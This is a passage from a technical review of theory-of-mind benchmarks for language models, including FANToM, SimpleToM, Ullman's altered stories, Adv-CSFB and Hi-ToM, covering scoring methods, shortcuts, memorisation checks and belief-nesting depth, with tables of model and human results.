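| Who knows the correct answer to "Where is Lena going?" | List | 37.8 | 51.1 | 90.6 |
| Does Priya know the correct answer? | Yes/no, for each person | 85.9 | 88.5 | – |
| Lena is going to Porto. Who knows this? | List | 36.4 | 63.6 | 90.6 |
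| Does Priya know this? | Yes/no, for each person | 90.3 | 92.1 | – |
| All of the above except free text | All correct | 12.3 | 26.6 | 87.5 |
| All of the above | All correct | 8.2 | 18.4 | – |

Questions about who knows the correct answer need an extra step because the solver must first find that answer in the conversation, while the other pair of questions supplies it.

To give a correct list, a model must judge every person correctly, so a list should be harder than any single yes/no question. If GPT-4 had answered each yes/no question correctly about 90% of the time and built its lists from those answers, it would have got roughly two-thirds of the four-person lists right (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). It got just over a third right, so it must often have given a different answer about the same person when the format changed.

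The human figures come from 11 student volunteers who worked through 32 sets and got 28 (87.5%) completely right. With so few sets, the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes/no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant after the lists, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* describes 87.5% as people's average per question, but in the original table it is the share of sets they got completely right, so a model's average per question should not be compared with it.

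### How all-correct scoring works

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of six questions correctly, and the chances are independent, it gets all six right for 0.9^6, or about 53%, of the stories. FANToM is stricter because a typical set requires about 12 answers even without free text, from two belief questions, two lists and almost four yes/no questions of each kind. At 90% each, the all-correct score would be about 28%.

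Errors are rarely independent, though. Three models could each answer 90% of the questions correctly, with six questions per story, and still get very different all-correct scores:

- If a model's errors all fall in the same stories, it gets everything wrong in 10% of them and scores 90%.
- If its errors are independent, it scores 53%.
- If no two errors ever fall in the same story, 60% of the stories contain one error each, and it scores 40%.

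Errors in FANToM cluster in the same sets of questions, probably because some conversations were harder to follow than others. Multiplying the students' scores on the three types of question they answered gives 77%, the share of sets they would have got completely right if their errors were independent. They actually got 87.5%. For GPT-4, multiplying its belief score by its all-correct scores on the other two groups of questions gives 6%, about half its actual 12.3%.

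Errors that don't cluster are more revealing. Suppose a model says that Priya doesn't know about Porto but then lists her among the people who do. One answer is right, but the model can't have derived both from a single record of who heard what. Kim and colleagues call such isolated successes "illusory" theory of mind. They also checked whether models answered consistently about each character in the questions about who knows. GPT-4 did so for 67% of characters, and for 73% when prompted to think step by step.

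When a model's answers contradict each other, the direction of its errors can suggest which answer to distrust. When asked to list who knew a fact, models more often included people who had missed it than left out people who had heard it. With step-by-step prompting, they wrongly included fewer people, but most of them also left out more people who had heard the fact. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from models being more likely to treat people as unaware.

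All-correct scoring is a good test of consistency but a poor measure of how much a model understands. A rise from 0% to 2% could reflect a large improvement on individual questions or almost none, and one wrong label in the answer key can make a model fail the whole set. Designers should also report the score for each type of question.

### SimpleToM: knowing, predicting and judging

FANToM asks for the same knowledge in different formats. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, ask whether a model can use that knowledge. Every story has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow, with two options each:

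- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgement: she pays and does not report the mould. Is that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the solver has to know that people can't see through a closed can. The stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws and information on locked devices. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the team kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers accepted in every respect.

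The latest version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, has results for 21 models. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
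| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so these results may not hold for today's leading models. Newer models did not always do better. For example, the full o1 scored well below o1-preview on both behaviour and judgement.

Chance is 50% on every question, so a score of 10% can't come from guessing. Llama-3.1-405B chose "not reasonable" nine times out of ten. A much smaller model in the same family scored 54.6%, which is close to chance. The larger model's lower score suggests that it consistently follows a policy that conflicts with the answer key, and it is important to identify that policy.

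Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help on three models. The reminder repeats the awareness question and the model's answer to it, right or wrong. Each cell gives the behaviour score, then the judgement score.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
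| Reminder | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Step by step, considering what each person is aware of | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and the more specific prompt | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

Telling models to think step by step helped much less than telling them what to think about. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, without considering that the neighbour knew nothing about the snake. With the more specific prompt, it said that the neighbour would offer to help carry the toolbox.

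### Unused knowledge or a different reading?

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models can work out what people know but fail to apply it. For behaviour, this is the more likely explanation. The reminder contains only the awareness question and the model's own earlier answer, yet it raised the three scores by about 30 to 33 points. GPT-4o's written reasoning also suggests that the models weren't predicting the plot, even though a story that mentions a venomous snake usually goes on to involve it. The reasoning was about what a neighbour who knew or suspected the danger would do, and didn't mention how stories tend to go.

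For judgement questions, a different reading is harder to rule out, because "reasonable" can mean either sensible given what the person knew or right given the facts. In one story, William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker who invites him to a volleyball tournament expects him to accept eagerly. Even with the more specific prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the coworker's expectation unreasonable, because the coworker should have allowed for reasons to decline, whether or not they knew about the bite. Some people would agree. Claude had considered what the coworker knew, so the disagreement is about manners.

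Gu and colleagues tested other wordings, such as "Was it wrong of Mary?", and no score rose above 30%. They take this as evidence that the wording doesn't explain the low scores. However, the reworded questions they print still mention what the character did not do, as in "chose to pay for the crisps and not report the mould". This suggests that Mary could have reported the mould, which would require her to know about it. A better test would leave out that clause, or ask whether she acted reasonably given what she knew.

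People seem to read the questions as intended, since their accuracy on a sample of 50 stories stayed fairly steady across the three types. The models' answers therefore differ from people's, whatever the reason, which matters if a model is used to judge real conduct.

A larger problem is that every main character in SimpleToM is unaware. The right answers are always "no", the uninformed action and "reasonable", so a solver that assumes ignorance gets full marks, as it does on a Sally-Anne test without true-belief controls. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the 3B version scored 62.1%. The smaller model more likely did better because it tends to answer "no" than because it understands minds better. The prompt results are also ambiguous, since telling a model to consider what people are "aware or not aware of" may improve its reasoning or may just make it more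 likely to assume ignorance. Adding matching stories in which Mary looks inside the can first would distinguish between these explanations.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) looked further into whether models have the knowledge but don't use it, testing three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Showing it one answered behaviour question from the same kind of situation raised that score to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to reason from what a character knows, judgement should have improved too. The model may instead have learned to choose the uninformed action. Saxena and colleagues say that recovery under such help does not prove the knowledge was there from the start.

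### The same benchmark under different settings

Saxena and colleagues' starting figures for Llama-3.1-8B don't match the earlier ones, although the stories are the same.

| Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Saxena and colleagues | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |

Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 41.7% overall when Gu and colleagues tested it and 69.4% when Saxena and colleagues did. Gu and colleagues asked models to reply with a letter. Saxena and colleagues instead calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each option and counted the more probable option as its answer. They added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens without adjusting for length, which put longer options at a disadvantage. The prompts also differed, so the scoring method may not explain the whole 28-point difference.

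Reasoning settings also matter, though small samples can make their effect hard to see. In the results that de Haan and colleagues compiled from Kim and colleagues' 2025 study, o1's all-correct score on FANToM was 28.3% at low reasoning effort, 30.2% at medium and 37.9% at high. The scores tend to differ by multiples of about 1.9 points, which suggests that there were only about 53 question sets and that low and medium effort probably differ by one set. On SimpleToM's 1,147 stories, high effort raised o1's behaviour score by only 1.4 points over the default.

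More reasoning effort affects models differently. On ParaphrasedToMi, it made o3-mini better at false beliefs and much worse at true ones. For o1, accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49%, while accuracy on false beliefs stayed above 95%. De Haan and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and that all-correct scoring increases this advantage. This explanation fits the FANToM results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which scored far above GPT-4o's 11.1%, but not those for o3-mini, which never scored above 1.9%.

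De Haan and colleagues also tested a version of Claude on 14 altered versions of simple theory-of-mind stories, with its reasoning on and off. It earned 71% of the available points with reasoning and 50% without. The score without reasoning depends partly on a generous marking rule. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude said he would believe the box held shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself and earned half marks, though its first answer alone would have earned none.

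A model's score can change between runs even when the prompt and model name stay the same. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4 under the version name "0613" in June 2023 and again in October. Its all-correct score on the short FANToM conversations fell from 12.3% to 4.1%, so papers should report the date of the run as well as the model, prompt, reasoning setting and scoring rule.

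## Checking for shortcuts and memorised items

A benchmark can be easier than it looks if its items contain a shortcut, a regularity that gives the right answer without any reasoning about mental states. Designers can expose a shortcut by changing a story so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Contamination, where the items were in the model's training data, can also raise scores. Designers can check for it by testing whether the model can recite the items, or by comparing its scores on old and new items.

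### Changing the story so that the usual answer is wrong

The best-known altered stories date from February 2023, the same month as Kosinski's study. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman took two stories that GPT-3.5 had solved and made four small changes to each. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The correct answers to the original stories were that Sam expects chocolate and that John thinks the cat is in the basket. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 still assigned to those answers after each change made them wrong.

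| Story | Change | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Bag | A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes her | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
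| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a program answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, its accuracy is about 99%, yet it probably hasn't learned to multiply.

Eight altered stories are weak evidence, though, because even a typing error can reverse a result. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that GPT-3.5 also failed the transparent bag story when it had to complete the sentence "She loves eating". Ullman later corrected this, and the cause was apparently an accidental double space. GPT-3.5's top completion was "popcorn" (58%) with one space and "chocolate" (53%) with two. A designer therefore needs many stories for each kind of change.

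Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) built a larger set of 183 items, called Adv-CSFB, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's hints.) They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories, following Ullman's changes, and added true-belief versions of the stories about mislabelled containers.

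The table shows results for two models on the stories in which an object moves.

| Version of the story | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4, the newer model, scored 97.5% on the original stories and 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move. Newer models had generally improved on both kinds of story but were getting worse at the other three altered kinds. A benchmark made only of the original stories would have shown only the improvement. The groups are small, however, and a score of 68.8%, for instance, probably means 11 right answers out of 16.

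### Newer models and newly written stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a recent model may have trained on them. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories based on the same changes. They reported scores for seven stories with two questions each, covering every kind of change except the question about the person who moved the object. A right answer with sound reasoning earned full marks, and a nearly right one earned half marks.

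The reasoning models did well on five of the stories. On the ten questions about them, Claude with reasoning scored 100%, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. Claude without reasoning scored 70%. GPT-5 scored zero on only one question, about which way a driver who cannot read will turn at a road sign. That question has no obvious answer.

All five model settings scored zero on the other two stories, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one. In that story, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu puts the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. According to the answer key for both, Adu will see where the flower is when he comes back.

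De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene. But the reasoning models did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, which also depends on looking into a container. Readers of that story are told that the contents are visible, while readers of the flower stories have to infer it. The models may therefore have trouble inferring what someone can see, whether or not that involves anything like a mental picture.

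The answer key is also disputable. In Ullman's story about the cat on the basket, John looks around the room when he returns. The new version leaves this out but keeps the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could take to mean that he hasn't noticed the flower yet. The stories by Nematzadeh and colleagues had the same problem, because their answers depended on whether people who enter a room see everything in it. Claude does not seem to have considered both readings, though. Its reasoning summary for the chest story described a classic false-belief task and didn't mention what Adu would see on entering.

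There is only one story for each kind of change, and its two questions are almost the same. A model that can solve 80% of such stories will still fail any given one 20% of the time. So many models are unlikely to have failed the same two stories by chance, but the same unclear wording could have misled them all. Thirty stories of each kind, with human answers for comparison, would be far more informative. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

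### What a failure on an altered story means

Hu, Ullman and colleagues later pointed out that a model can fail an altered story for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. The changes make a story longer and add things to keep track of, and some require physical reasoning. If a model fails because it doesn't know what "transparent" implies, we learn little about how it reasons about beliefs. Strachan and colleagues found that people also do worse on altered stories, although the models in that study did much worse than people.

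The wording can also mislead. In one Adv-CSFB story, a hard drive holds audio files but is "confusingly" labelled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues note that "confusingly" leads a reader to expect someone to be confused, which is the wrong answer here. A reader may also assume that the writer mentioned the label for a reason, whereas a child watching puppets can disregard it. Shapira and colleagues similarly suspected that models trained to be helpful treat every detail in a prompt as important.

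One way to find out why a model fails is to supply the missing inferences one at a time. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, using 14 stories in which Anna finds a transparent container with a false label. They collected 20 answers from GPT-4 for each version.

| Wording | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
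| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 20% |
| Anna also looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Stating that the container was see-through made no difference. Adding that Anna recognised the contents raised accuracy to 90%. The versions about the label and visualising show that most of this gain did not come from the added sentence's length or its mention of a mental state. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what it holds.

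This demand is probably not unrelated to minds. The ATOMS inventory lists working out what people know from what they can see as a separate part of theory of mind, and the classic tasks depend on it. The sentence that helped most also nearly gives away the answer, since a character who recognises the ice cream knows that it is ice cream. Hu and colleagues are right that a failure can have many causes, but this experiment suggests that GPT-4's problem was at least partly with perceptual access.

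Hu and colleagues recommend control questions for the other skills an altered story requires. For the flower on the suitcase, one control could ask whether a person in the doorway can see the flower. If the model answers no, its wrong answer about Adu's belief may come from misunderstanding the scene rather than from failing to reason about beliefs. If it answers yes but still predicts that Adu will go to the chest, it has probably failed to use that fact in working out what Adu would notice.

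### Finding shortcuts in the items themselves

Altered stories show only whether a model relies on patterns the designer thought of. Other shortcuts can be harder to spot. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Swapping the rooms would reveal this shortcut, because the model would then give the wrong answer.

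Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used stories that control for several such patterns. Each of their 12 scenarios has 16 versions, which combine four choices:

- The character either sees the object move or is away.
- The last sentence says either where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character looks for it.
- Either location can come first in the text.
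- Either location can be the last one mentioned.

Every story mentions both locations twice, so a solver can't succeed by naming the more frequent one, the first one or the last one.

The researchers tested how far patterns in written language can explain people's answers to false-belief questions. They gave the stories to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two locations. They treated these probabilities as a measure of what can be learned from text. If text patterns fully explained people's answers, then knowing whether the character had seen the move would not improve predictions of those answers based on a model's probabilities.

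That was not the case for any of the 41 models. In 14 of them, the probabilities shifted reliably with what the character had seen, always in the right direction. The models chose the right location 56.4% of the time on average, and the best ones reached 74.5%. The 613 people tested, who each read one story, scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Seven models too large to run locally, with up to 72 billion parameters, scored no higher than 73.4%.

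These results do not show the limit of what models can learn from text, because the models completed a sentence without reasoning first and the sample left out the leading commercial models. The results also do not show that the 14 models used a shortcut, since a model could also learn from text to keep track of who knows what. The study gives designers a useful baseline, because a benchmark on which a small model scores 75% without reasoning first leaves little room to separate stronger models.

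Both people and models were also more likely to choose the object's original location when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". This effect was about as large in people as in the average model, unlike the effect of the character's knowledge. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" implies the belief may be wrong, as it often does in ordinary writing. If a benchmark uses "thinks" mainly in its false-belief items, the verb itself will help a model answer them.

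### Training a small model on the benchmark

A designer can also look for shortcuts without guessing what they are. In *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, Soubki and Rambow (2025) trained three old language models, of 110 to 248 million parameters, on part of each of four benchmarks and tested them on the rest. Such small models are unlikely to have much theory of mind, so they should do well only if the items have patterns that are easy to learn.

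| Benchmark | Questions | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Awareness | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Judgement | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Behaviour | 96.6% |
| BigToM | Initial belief not stated | 96.7% |
| BigToM | Initial belief stated | 92.8% |
| FANToM | Yes/no | 65.8% |
| FANToM | Multiple choice | 49.3% |
| Common-ToM (real conversations) | All | 61.3% |

Small models can be trained to get perfect scores on SimpleToM because its main characters are all unaware, so the right answers to the awareness and judgement questions never change. Much larger models without such training did badly on the judgement questions, which shows they weren't using this shortcut. A high score from a trained small model therefore shows that a benchmark has a weakness, but not that the published scores of models without such training are too high.

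The BigToM result is more surprising because the small models matched the answer key over 90% of the time, even though the people who relabelled the items for Kim and colleagues often disagreed. The models must have learned regularities that people don't notice or don't use, such as how GPT-4 tends to phrase the stories and resolve unclear cases.

The three small models did no better than guessing on FANToM's multiple-choice questions. This is some evidence that the questions contain no shortcuts, but not proof, because a larger model might find patterns these three missed.

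Of the 16 studies Soubki and Rambow surveyed, only six had checked the finished items for patterns that a machine might exploit. Every study that found models beating people on some measure had skipped this kind of check. That doesn't prove that shortcuts produced the high scores, since models may also do well on a sound benchmark. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that shortcuts alone can yield scores of up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks. Questions that only require state tracking, including many about beliefs, were more vulnerable to shortcuts than questions about intentions.

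### Looking for memorised items

Keller and Eisenmann say the wording of the older tests was probably in GPT-4's training data. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that includes one on reasoning about knowledge and belief. They also found that models tended to score higher on older benchmarks. This could be a sign of contamination, but designers also make new benchmarks harder as models improve.

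Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) tested directly for memorisation in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*. They sampled 100 items from each of five benchmarks and asked GPT-3.5-Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a given text, to complete them. They counted exact matches and measured similarity by the number of characters that would have to change to turn the completion into the original. The last column shows the best accuracy they reported for models told to reason step by step.

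| Benchmark | Completed word for word | Average similarity | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 52% | 89% | 63% |
| FANToM | 35% | 74% | 40% |
| MindGames | 2% | 64% | 55% |
| Adv-CSFB | 0% | 51% | 71% |
| SocialIQa (everyday social situations) | 0% | 40% | 74% |

A model that had memorised the answers to 52% of ToMi's questions and solved 60% of the rest would score 81% (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.6 ≈ 0.81). But the best accuracy was 63%, and the two benchmarks with the most word-for-word completions did not have the highest scores. Huang and colleagues found no clear sign that memorisation affected performance.

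However, this is weak evidence that memorisation is harmless. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so FANToM scores might have been lower still without memorisation. Huang and colleagues also tested memory in one model and accuracy in others, and they warn that their result may not apply to other models. A better test would use one model and one benchmark, and compare the model's accuracy on items it can complete from memory with its accuracy on the rest.

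A model can sometimes complete an item exactly without having seen it. Kim and colleagues published FANToM in October 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-3.5-Instruct. Because a related OpenAI model wrote FANToM's conversations, the text may have been easy for GPT-3.5-Instruct to predict even without training on it. ToMi's stories are also more predictable than ordinary prose because they use a few fixed sentence patterns, even though its designers removed some regularities. A model that fails to complete an item may still have trained on it, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

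Contamination can also happen after a benchmark's release. Hu and colleagues describe what they call "training away", in which a company updates a model on the items it got wrong. They compare it to a program that answers multiplication questions from a list and adds each question it misses to the list. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. For this reason, Ullman had declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories, and joked that even the eight he printed would probably cause trouble for later researchers. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, because these do not change between tests. If the training data is also public, researchers can search it for the benchmark's items.

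For a closed model, the most practical test is to write new items by the same method as the old ones and compare the scores. The new items must be as hard as the old ones, which a designer can check by having people answer both sets. With 100 items in each set, a drop from 90% to 75% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a five-point drop could easily be.

### Vetting a new benchmark

Designers can do most of these checks before release, starting with the cheapest:

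1. **Try crude rules.** Score a program that always gives the most common answer, one that names the last place mentioned and one that assumes every character is mistaken. Also give a model the questions without the stories. If any of these scores well above chance, rebalance the items.
2. **Train a small model on part of the benchmark.** Keep all the questions about one story, and all stories from one template, either in the training part or in the test part, so that the model can't succeed by remembering a near copy. If it scores well, test it on stories with a new structure, as Sclar and colleagues did with the model they had trained on ToMi.
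3. **Write altered versions of a sample of stories.** Some should change the right answer and others only the wording. Write at least 30 for each kind of change, because one or two stories can't show whether a model has a general weakness.
4. **Add control questions.** For every altered story, ask separately about any physical fact or unusual word that the answer depends on.
5. **Have people answer the original and altered stories without seeing the key.** If they often disagree with the key on an altered story, rewrite it before using it to judge a model.
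6. **Keep some items private.** Choose them at random from the same pool as the public ones. When a new model comes out, compare its scores on the two sets, and ask it to continue some of the public items from their opening lines. Sending private items to a company's servers may expose them, so write replacements from time to time.

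## Counting the beliefs and events a solver must track

A benchmark that passes every check for shortcuts can still mix easy and hard items. Designers would like to tell them apart from the text alone. The obvious measures are how deeply a question nests beliefs and how many events the story contains.

### How Hi-ToM nests beliefs

In 2023, van Duijn and colleagues found that several chat models beat seven- and eight-year-olds on the first-order Sally-Anne story, but only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did so on the second-order one. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the story generator of Nematzadeh and colleagues to ask about more deeply nested beliefs, up to the fourth order.

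In a Hi-ToM story, five people enter a room where an object sits in a container. One published story starts with a pear in a red chest. Each person in turn may move the object, then leaves the room before the next person acts.

| Person, in order of leaving | Action before leaving | Where the pear is when they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | moves the pear | blue suitcase |
| Charlotte | none | blue suitcase |
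| Benjamin | none | blue suitcase |
| Aiden | moves the pear | blue crate |
| Isabella | moves the pear | red chest |

Under the rules printed with each story, people see everything until they leave, and everyone knows the order in which people left. Isabella thinks that Aiden thinks the pear is in the crate, because he left before she moved it. If the question adds Benjamin ("Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks the pear is?"), the answer is the suitcase, the last place where all three saw it. The answer for a chain of any length is where the pear was when the first of the named people left.

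Half the stories also contain lies, told in public or in private after people have left the room. Listeners believe a speaker who left after them. When Aiden claims that the pear is in a blue drawer, Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin believe him, but Isabella does not. Stories have one to three rounds of this game. The solver chooses among 15 containers, so random guessing is right about 6.7% of the time.

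### Why scores fall with depth, and sometimes rise

The best-known result from Hi-ToM is that scores fall from nearly perfect on questions about reality to nearly zero at the fourth order. Part of this fall comes from the scoring rule. Hi-ToM uses a form of all-correct scoring, which gives credit for a question only if the model also answers every lower-order question about the story correctly, so scores can never rise with depth. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would score 80% on reality questions but 33% at the fourth order.

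Ordinary accuracy also fell, however. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on questions about reality but scored only somewhat above 20% on fourth-order questions. It often seemed to ignore some of the layers of belief in the question. Its fourth-order answer matched its own first-order answer 60% of the time, while the correct answers to those two questions matched only 22% of the time.

The table shows more recent results. The first four rows come from *Mind the Perspective*, which prompted models to reason step by step on 80 questions per order. The last two come from *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) and show a small model before and after training on Hi-ToM questions, none of them fourth-order.

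| Model on Hi-ToM | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93.8% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 58.8% |
| Small model, untrained | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Small model, trained | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

GPT-5.4's score drops sharply between first-order and second-order questions. It later rises by an amount small enough to be chance, but shows no sign of falling further. The trained model scores highest on the deepest questions.

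The structure of the stories may explain this. A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so it must include the first or second person to leave. A solver could ignore the question and always give the object's location when the first person left. In a one-round story without lies, if the question names people at random, this solver would be right at least 20% of the time at the first order, 40% at the second, 60% at the third and 80% at the fourth, because that is how often the question includes the first person to leave. Deeper questions therefore have more predictable answers, and a model trained on enough of these stories could learn to exploit this. Nobody has shown that the small model did so, and the lies complicate the rule, but scoring this crude solver would be an easy check.

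*Mind the Perspective* also tested RecToM, a method that rebuilds the story one character at a time. It works out what the first named person saw, then what the second person saw within that version, and so on. Answering a fourth-order question then only requires finding the object in the final version. With this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered all 400 questions correctly. A solver that keeps good records and knows the benchmark's rules can therefore answer Hi-ToM's questions regardless of their depth.

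Some of Hi-ToM's apparent difficulty comes from its answer key. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the released data contain every question twice, in two prompt formats, and that the two copies have different answers for 138 of the 600 questions. These conflicts affect no reality or first-order questions, but they affect 35, 48 and 55 of the 120 questions at the second, third and fourth orders, respectively. A solver that gives the same answer to both copies must get one of them wrong, so if a tester scores both, even a perfect solver can reach only 85%, 80% and 77% at those orders. That decline would seem to show that nesting makes questions harder. Faulty labels do not explain the falling scores in *Mind the Perspective*, because RecToM matched every label on the same questions.

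### How adults do on deeper questions

Street and colleagues compared models with adults on seven handwritten stories of about 200 words each. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. The researchers matched the two sets in length and used the factual statements to check whether people had forgotten the story or failed to follow a long sentence. More than 29,000 people each judged one statement.

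Street and colleagues count the solver's own mental state as the first order, so their sixth order is at most the fifth order in Hi-ToM.

| Order, as Street and colleagues count | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |

Only Flan-PaLM, a Google model, did steadily worse as the beliefs became more deeply nested. Adults did best at the fifth order. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process for deeply nested beliefs and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. A simpler explanation is that one or two confusing statements could produce a dip, because each order has only 14 statements, which the researchers presented in four ways to give 56 results.

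The same numbers weaken the claim that GPT-4 beats adults at the sixth order. GPT-4 got 52 of the 56 results right and adults got 46, but Street and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. The adult score also reflects the majority's judgment on each statement rather than a typical person's accuracy. The researchers gave adults credit for a statement if more than half judged it correctly, so a statement that 55% of people got right counts the same as one that everybody got right.

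Adults scored seven percentage points higher on the factual statements than on those about mental states, and GPT-4 scored six points higher. Remembering a long sentence therefore accounts for some of the difficulty, but probably not all of it.

### Counting the events behind each belief

You et al. propose "effective order" as a better measure of a question's depth than the number of names in it. They start with the first name in the chain and add the others one at a time, finding the latest event that settles the answer for each version. The effective order is the number of different events they find.

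In the story about the pear, consider "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Emma thinks the pear is?", before anyone lies:

- Isabella's own belief depends on her moving the pear to the chest.
- What she thinks Aiden believes depends on Aiden moving it to the crate.
- What she thinks Aiden thinks Benjamin believes depends on Emma moving it to the suitcase.
- Adding Emma changes nothing, because all four of them saw her move it.

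Three different events determine the four steps, so the effective order is three. If the question names the same people in reverse order, starting with Emma, her move determines every step and the effective order is one. Both questions are fourth order in the usual sense, and the answer to both is the suitcase.

Few published questions require a solver to track as many events as the question has layers. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions do, and the average effective order across all 120 is 2.07. In ToMi, 36.2% of second-order questions require as many events as layers, as do 6.6% of ExploreToM's second-order questions about location. The highest effective order in the stories by Street and colleagues was three, although You and colleagues used a language model to identify the events in those stories. Some of the stories also state a nested belief outright, so one sentence gives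 the solver several layers.

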